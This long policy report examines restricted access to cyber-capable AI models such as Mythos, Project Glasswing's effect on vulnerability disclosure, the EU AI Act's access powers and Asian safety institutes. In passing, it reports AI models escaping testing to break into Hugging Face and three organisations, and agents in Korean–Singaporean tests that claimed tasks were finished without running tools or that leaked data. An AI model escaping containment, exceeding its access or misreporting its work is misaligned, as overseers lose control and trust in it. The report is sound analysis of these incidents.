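The private groups with the closest access to the companies are even more concentrated. METR is based in Berkeley, California, and six of its staff have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since October. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are also in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Apollo Research began in London.

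OpenAI's assessors each work on an agreed set of questions and publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors' locations are unsurprising, because few organisations do this work and it is easier to place staff inside a company in the same city. But evaluators who want this access have to build a relationship with a handful of Californian companies, which would be harder for a group in Nairobi or Delhi, however good its research.

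### Narrow release and the promise to widen it

The most obvious argument for keeping the programmes small is the risk of leaks. The technology analyst Carmi Levy, whom ComplexDiscovery quoted from CSO Online, accepted that more partners would mean more defenders but warned that they would also give attackers more targets, and pointed to two earlier breaches involving Mythos. Another argument is that some organisations may lack the engineers to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic said in June that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. If so, giving such organisations the model could leave them with long lists of open vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

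These arguments support security checks and help with repairs better than they support a limit of 200 organisations. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". His comment understates how many people use software from Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose repairs reach users everywhere, but it is fairer for the many organisations that write or configure their own systems.

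Companies also gained a good deal of power by choosing who could defend themselves first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A large American bank is better placed to lobby than a ministry in a small country. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best suited to host work on this scale, but in December it was still deciding who got access, jointly with the US government for the top tier.

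Both companies said from the start that they wanted to widen access. OpenAI expected to do so as it got better at verifying identities and spotting misuse. Anthropic promised more partners in the US and overseas, and eventually general access to Mythos-level abilities. It has added partners as promised, growing from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then opening applications, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has kept its promise to add partners overseas. Withholding members' names makes sense because attackers could target them, but that reason hardly applies to a count of approved organisations by country.

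When organisations get access matters as much as how many get it. The first partners had Mythos six months before other security teams could apply for it. If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November. An organisation that joined in October may therefore have received Mythos for defence at about the same time as attackers could download a comparable model.

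## What early access changed for software security

Project Glasswing's first partners disclosed far more flaws in their own products after gaining access to Mythos Preview, and they seem to have fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, estimated in November 2026 that access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms that could not use the model. The effect on attacks is much less certain, and the data include almost nothing about countries without large software firms.

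### How Mosk compared the firms

Software companies and researchers publish flaws on an international register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, usually with a fix. Each entry has a date and names the affected products, and many credit whoever found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

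Thirteen American firms count as having access: the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from access throughout. The group includes Huawei and Lenovo, but two makers of home and office routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40 per cent of its flaws in the year around the launch. Mosk also added Russian firms, which changed nothing because they had published only 10 flaws in that year. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June.

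The method, difference-in-differences, uses the change in the excluded group to estimate what would have happened to the partners anyway. Mosk's monthly averages show how it works:

| Flaws disclosed per month | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.23 times |

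If the average Glasswing firm's disclosures had grown only as fast as the Chinese group's, it would have disclosed about 36 flaws a month in the second period (29.2 × 1.23). It disclosed 115.5, or 3.2 times as many. The calculation assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Mythos.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, at 2.2 times, because it gives every firm equal weight, while the simple average depends mostly on the largest firms. Google's monthly count of flaws rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September. The Linux Foundation's rose only from 8.9 to 9.5, so "more than doubled" describes a typical partner but not all of them.

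### More flaws, and more serious ones

The partners disclosed about 150 per cent more high-impact flaws than they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the partners were not simply clearing a backlog. The most direct sign that the model produced new discoveries is that the partners' own security teams found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from four.

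Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found a similar surge among 21 major software and hardware organisations. These organisations published about 1,550 high- or critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before Mythos. Several of them, including Adobe and Qualcomm, were not launch partners. Epoch AI had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of a general rush to look for flaws.

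Mosk tested whether the extra work slowed repairs using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when each fix arrives. The partners were no slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. But these records include only flaws that a vendor has already fixed, so they could miss a long queue of unfixed ones. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

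### Whether attacks fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share is not evidence of a large gain in security. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them. If it then publishes another 1,000 that no attacker knew about, the share halves even though attackers are still using the same 14.

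Mosk accepts this explanation and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established". Both before and after the launch, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. This rules out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The steady rate is still mildly reassuring, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and they did not seem to use the additional flaws. If partners are now finding flaws before attackers can, the benefit should appear later, since most of the zero-days that attackers used in 2026 were probably developed before the launch.

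### What happened to outside researchers

Independent researchers find many flaws in large companies' software and earn bounties for reporting them. When Mythos Preview launched, they had no access to it and had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams credited with a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and were no more likely to stop work.

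Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies without access, as skilled people began searching their code instead. The decline is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for a researcher who had mostly worked on partners' code, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Outsiders as a whole reported about three times as many flaws in partners' products as before. Most of that increase came from people with no credits in 2024, some of whom may have been using public AI models.

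### How much of the increase came from Mythos

Anthropic chose partners by their reach, so the partners also had unusually large and well-funded security teams. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting differences like these, but not of other changes that arrived with the model, such as the free credits and considerable urgency that Glasswing brought. Epoch AI argues in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on looking for them.

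The Chinese firms also lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos drops from about 120 per cent to 63 per cent. The lower estimate is probably too low, because some launch partners already had Mythos in March.

Compared with the 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, and much less certain. Those firms are more like the partners, but the comparison covers just two months after the launch. Some of them may also have been among the 40-odd unnamed organisations that received Mythos in April, which would hide part of the effect. Oracle, for example, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and to 718 between June and September.

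China's disclosure rules also complicate the comparison. Since 2021 China has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and has barred people from sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. Unchanged rules would not bias the comparison, but a secret tightening in April 2026 would have made the partners look better. Mosk found no sign of one. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and outside researchers received more credits for flaws in Chinese products. Flaws that the authorities kept out of every database cannot be detected from public data.

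A test using a false launch date, one year before the real one, found no effect, so disclosure was not already rising faster at the partners than at the Chinese firms. Access to Mythos very likely did increase disclosure, but the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison used.

### How far ahead Mythos was

The gap between Mythos and the alternatives was largest in building attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the leading American models with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. ExploitBench, one of the tests, uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of 16 goals it reaches across all the flaws, from crashing the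 program to running any code the attacker chooses.

| Model | Open weights | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos on the puzzles. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, which is what most Glasswing partners wanted. A working exploit still helps defenders, because it proves that a suspected flaw is real. The scores exaggerate the gap for ordinary users, because CAISI tested the American models without some of the safeguards on their public versions, and GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit.

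Open-weight models soon improved. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so their lead in points was larger than in June.

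The gap narrowed again in August with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's comparison, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime.

### What cheaper models can find

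Being left out of Glasswing matters much less if a free model can find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system. He tested eight small open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that all eight detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost pennies to run. Another worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

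The test was much easier than the task Mythos had performed. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models received the relevant code along with hints about what to look for. Mythos had to search whole programs. Fort replied in the comments on the essay that AISLE's full system had also found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software such as curl and OpenSSL. That is better evidence, but it supports the case for expert-built systems more than the claim that anyone can download a small model and match Mythos.

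Other evidence suggests that cheaper search works. The Indian Express opinion article *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* cites research in which a coordinated group of open-weight Kimi models found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran Mythos on code that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

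Cost can also favour weaker models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But someone would have to check the results, so a model with fewer false alarms may be cheaper overall for an organisation with few engineers.

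### Whom withholding delays

Attackers can use the same substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each group without access to a restricted AI model obtains an adequate substitute at a random time. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, do so at a rate λS, and ordinary defenders at a rate λD. In this model, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get exactly when λS is greater than λD.

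Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its rate, so after one year the chance is 61 per cent for attackers and 50 per cent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start would add more to defenders' expected capability after one year, because they would otherwise have been less likely to have a substitute by then.

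Even then, release may be the wrong choice. Petty criminals have few other ways to get a capable model, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a released one, and nobody can recall published weights. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31 per cent, lasting control in 18 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, lasting control came out best in 32 per cent of combinations.

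Glasswing resembles early access for defenders, although Anthropic has not released the weights. Ignoring any planned release date, the chance that defenders finish their repairs before attackers obtain a substitute model is μ/(μ + λS), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish repairs and λS is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute. If defenders took five months on average and attackers took six, defenders would finish first about 55 per cent of the time. If attackers took only two months, the figure would fall to 29 per cent.

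Nobody has measured these rates. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models makes six months seem reasonable, but that lag is the time between release dates, not the time until attackers can use a model. A spy agency might steal a model sooner, and a criminal gang might take longer to learn to use one.

Restrictions can also slow defenders during an attack. Commey describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during internal tests in July. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers.

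### Countries without large software firms

Mosk measured firms that publish flaws, so the main comparison leaves out countries with no such firms. The study shows that Chinese firms disclosed fewer additional flaws in the products they make. It cannot show that being outside Glasswing left a country less secure, because people in China and in the countries left out may still have gained a lot from repairs to software they share with the rest of the world.

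A fix helps only after someone installs it, and Mosk had no data on installation. In Commey's formula, a hospital that took 20 months on average to install a fix would beat attackers who took six months on average only 23 per cent of the time. Organisations that update slowly could even be worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the weakness in the old version. The number of partners' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly the same as the rise in disclosed flaws. Mosk found no matching rise in attacks, but one of the two catalogues used for that result concentrates on US government networks. Both may be less likely to record attacks on a ministry in a poor country.

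A country's share of the benefit also depends on the equipment it uses. Many African networks rely on Chinese equipment, whose makers could not use Mythos. Attacks on Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, typically came to light 175 days after the flaw was published, compared with a median of the same day for the partners' products. Six months of data may therefore miss much of the harm. Software that a local company wrote for a tax office or a bank may never appear on the CVE list.

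Such countries could use open-weight models to check their own systems, but the strongest ones need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the graphics chips that AI models generally use. Smaller models can run on ordinary servers, and Fort's test suggests they could be useful to someone who already knows where to look. Countries without a software industry are likely to have few such people. These countries may gain more at first from installing existing fixes faster, because most successful attacks use flaws that are already known, as The Indian Express article points out.

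## The European Union's legal powers and late access

The European Union, unlike Britain, has a legal right to demand access to a frontier model, yet it tested a version of Mythos five months after Britain did. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. But hardly any frontier developers are European, and in May 2026 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued that European regulators still depended on American companies to volunteer access.

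### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it, but only if the documents leave compliance unclear or the Office is investigating a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger from a highly capable model that could spread across the Union. Article 93 covers remedies, from better safeguards to withdrawing or recalling the model.

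The articles call these demands "requests", but a company that refuses access can be fined. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

Commission Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. In urgent cases, if a company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

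The same regulation may make it harder to find testers. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced private evaluators, have agreements with OpenAI.

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the three articles unchanged. Its main change for the AI Office is to give it sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Exceptions include systems used by courts, police forces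 and border authorities, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The Office had few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. The Office did have some testing experience. The European Commission says it was one of three Network members that ran tests of AI agents' hacking skills in 2025. The Commission plans to fund a new European evaluation capacity but does not expect it to be working until 2027, according to its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

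### Models that are not sold in Europe

The AI Office generally has no power over a model that its developer has kept off the European market. The Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on that market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, even free of charge. It exempts research and testing before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers must assess their models before supplying them in Europe, but the AI Office has no general right to take part. If it wants pre-deployment access like AISI's, it will probably have to ask developers for it.

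A restricted release can still count as placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples include offering a model through a cloud service or programming interface. The definition sets no minimum number of customers. Mythos Preview therefore probably entered the European market when the first EU company in Project Glasswing used it.

The AI Office's claim to Mythos 5 is even stronger, because the model shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. From August the Office could argue that the underlying model was already on the European market and that only the safeguards differed. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in court. The Office had a much weaker claim to Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations at first. A developer can therefore avoid the EU's strongest powers by keeping its most dangerous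 models out of Europe, even though European officials have most reason to examine those models.

It is disputed whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers such incidents because of the testing exemption. A Commission official answered that the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

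The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission some support, since the models attacked live systems. But neither company intended to run a real-world test, and a judge might find that decisive. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another possible argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

The AI Office first used its power to request information on 29 August, when it sent formal requests, some of them about security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the escapes, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests. In early December, people familiar with the matter expected formal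 proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, no EU body had access to it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups warned that Europe's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools, and called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

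OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber that month without being pressed. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without result. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not tell reporters whether it had formally asked for Mythos. But he warned that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

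The breakthrough came at a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. They also had to settle how far Anthropic could see into European systems during that use, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which cited the Financial Times. That concern was reasonable, because an agency that scans sensitive code with a company's model could also reveal the code's flaws to the company.

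The US export directive of 12 June interrupted the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the restrictions further complicated the talks, and that foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after the US relaxed its rules. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

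| Model | Release in 2026 | ENISA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, restricted | Offered at the end of May; no confirmed access |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May, restricted | OpenAI offered it to the Commission, with ENISA a possible user |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, restricted | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not established | Access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | No access on 10 September |
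| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Access within about a week |

The GPT-5.6-Cyber entry comes from *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so it is unclear how many safeguards the testers had to work around. In October, Anthropic gave existing Glasswing members access to the newest Mythos. That should have included ENISA if Anthropic counted it as a member, but neither side has confirmed this.

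It is also unclear whether the AI Office has tested any version of Mythos. In May, Regnier named the Office among the possible users of OpenAI's model, along with ENISA and a Commission department. In his September announcement, he mentioned only ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

ENISA may have trouble turning the access into better security. Most Glasswing members use Mythos on software they maintain, whereas ENISA mainly advises others. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that in November ENISA was still working out how AI affected Europe's threat level. It also reports ENISA's finding that 45 per cent of surveyed IT service management providers took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems. Access to Mythos in April instead of September would have made little difference to those providers' customers unless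 the providers had also installed fixes faster.

### National bodies and companies

France has its own testing body, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which coordinates existing state organisations such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria. Germany's institute was still emerging in 2025.

Neither country can use the AI Act to get its own testers access to a frontier model, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. INESIA therefore has to negotiate with developers, as AISI does, unless the Commission appoints INESIA's experts to an evaluation. No national institute in the EU is known to have tested Mythos.

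Some European companies probably gained access to Mythos Preview before any of these public bodies did. Glasswing's June expansion reportedly included seven of the EU's 27 member states, among them Germany. A German supplier could have been using the model in early June, while ENISA was still discussing terms.

The Commission wants to make access more even. In its July action plan, it promised a European "blueprint" to help public and private organisations get advanced models for cybersecurity. The blueprint is guidance, so it cannot oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to accept anyone. The Commission also advised organisations to start looking for flaws using models they could already get, including open-source ones. For a hospital in Romania, that advice was probably more useful that summer than a promise about Mythos.

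### Law, market size and negotiation

Europe obtained its offer of access through negotiation. Anthropic invited ENISA two months before the AI Office could enforce anything, and OpenAI had volunteered its model even earlier. The approaching law very likely helped, since both companies knew the date and Regnier had publicly linked it to Mythos. But the Commission has not said that it used its powers to get the model in September, or whether the agreement would have been reached without them.

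The effect of the EU's market size is hard to separate from that of its law, because a fine or a recall matters only to a company that wants European customers. Britain has a much smaller market and no such law, yet AISI tested Mythos before ENISA had an invitation. Being a useful tester with good connections seems to have counted for more than market size in getting early access. Neither advantage was enough in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both Britain and the EU.

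Many in the industry argue that regulation delays Europe's access to new models. Google warned in 2025 that the EU's rules could stifle innovation, although it still planned to sign the Commission's code of practice. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In 2024, Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Having to prepare documents and risk assessments for the EU gives companies a reason to launch elsewhere first.

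That explanation fits Mythos poorly. Anthropic withheld the model from the public everywhere because of its capabilities, and the US government caused the longest interruption in access. ENISA also received access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, a month after the AI Office's powers took effect.

Regulation may have slowed access less directly, by making developers more careful about what they show European officials, as Adan and colleagues had expected in 2024. Unlike AISI, the Commission could act against a developer over what ENISA finds. On 11 September, the day after he announced ENISA's access, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public evidence that concern about such action prolonged the talks over Mythos, but it would have given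 Anthropic a reason to bargain hard over the terms.

The Commission has its own reason to be cautious, because formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the EU's dispute with President Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the US government responded by restricting exports again, as it did in June, the Commission could not use the AI Act to make the US government release the models.

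## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China

The safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore mostly write guides, build testing tools and examine models already on sale. These countries lack the EU's legal powers and Britain's record of testing American models before release. Japanese and Korean organisations received Mythos in June 2026 through ministries and a cybersecurity agency, rather than through the safety institutes. China has its own frontier developers and is outside the Network, though anyone can download many of its best models.

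### Japan's institute

Japan founded its institute in February 2024, following the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part in the institute, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). One of the five, the government IT agency IPA, houses the secretariat. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

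The institute's many parent bodies slow it down. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a "virtual organization" whose partners handle information under different rules and whose layers of governance make quick responses difficult. Limits on civil servants' pay and conditions also make recruitment harder, though the government plans to roughly double the institute's staff of about 30. A developer might also hesitate to share an unreleased model with the institute because its partners don't have common security rules.

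The institute's job is to research evaluation methods and standards, connect Japanese industry with academics, and work with institutes abroad. It has published guides to red-teaming and to choosing what to evaluate, and in September 2025 it released free software that turns the guides into tests. About ten companies then helped the institute plan improvements. Other publications cover data quality, responding to AI incidents, and appointing a chief AI officer. This work helps Japanese companies check their own products, but it gives the government little information about what the newest American models can do.

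The Japan AI Safety Institute's agreement with Anthropic covers exchanging information and best practice on how companies evaluate models, according to the institute's published summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The summary does not mention access to a model.

### South Korea's institute

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of ETRI, a research laboratory under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed the following month, provides for an institute to study AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level. One is a model that helps someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself.

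The Korean institute tests far more than Japan's. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, but the list it published in May gave only the models' names and the kinds of test. The main exception to this secrecy was Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao. Its results came out in December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that industry observers suspected the institute did not want to expose how far Korean models trailed foreign ones.

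In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore. The two institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their work well often still handled data unsafely, and some reported tasks as finished without running the required tools. The report labelled the models A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent could not tell which ones to avoid. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish nearly everything in future unless the company concerned objected, but said some names might stay hidden.

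The three leading American developers signed agreements with South Korea that spring. The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and the institute signed with OpenAI in June. The OpenAI agreement covers testing methods for high-risk fields and joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language data. The Anthropic agreement includes red-teaming of AI agents, according to Digital Today (2026). Anthropic says it will also exchange information on cyber threats.

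By August, none of this had led to a model being tested before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that all 42 evaluations came after release and that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model in advance. The 42 included Korean models, so the government had not arranged early access even to models built in its own country, and American reluctance cannot be the whole explanation.

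The ministry defended its record by telling Money Today that other governments had published even less. It said Britain had only two joint projects with the United States to show, while Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published no evaluations of commercial models. The claim about Britain is wrong unless the ministry was using a very narrow definition, because Britain's AISI had published its findings on Mythos in April.

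### Singapore and the regional count

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). The centre develops testing tools that it hopes will become international standards. Singapore also hosts a red-teaming challenge with foreign institutes, which Japanese private security companies joined in January 2026.

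Singapore's institute specialises in testing whole AI systems, including the tools and data connected to a model. According to the AI Security Institute, it advised evaluators in July to judge how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. The data-leak test with South Korea shows why that matters, since an agent can complete its task and still send a customer's records to the wrong person. This testing does not require an unreleased model. It is unclear whether the institute has tested any model before release or has a standing agreement with an American developer.

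North America, Europe and East Asia have seven of the Network's ten members, or eight if East Asia includes Singapore. But Singapore has only about six million of Southeast Asia's roughly 700 million people, and none of its neighbours belongs to the Network. Counting Singapore as part of East Asia hides the fact that almost all of Southeast Asia is missing.

Japan's institute does some work with the countries left out. It has exchanged views with Malaysia and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, and has run joint training with an ASEAN–Japan cybersecurity centre. The training may help those countries test systems they already use, but it gives them no part in the Network's decisions.

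### How Japan obtained Mythos

Japan's government began seeking access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns* reported that the government wanted to defend against cyberattacks, including some it believed came from China and Russia, and to learn about AI development. It negotiated with Anthropic and also approached the US government. On 12 May, officials from the country's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Japan. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the American side indicated it would consider the banks' request favourably.

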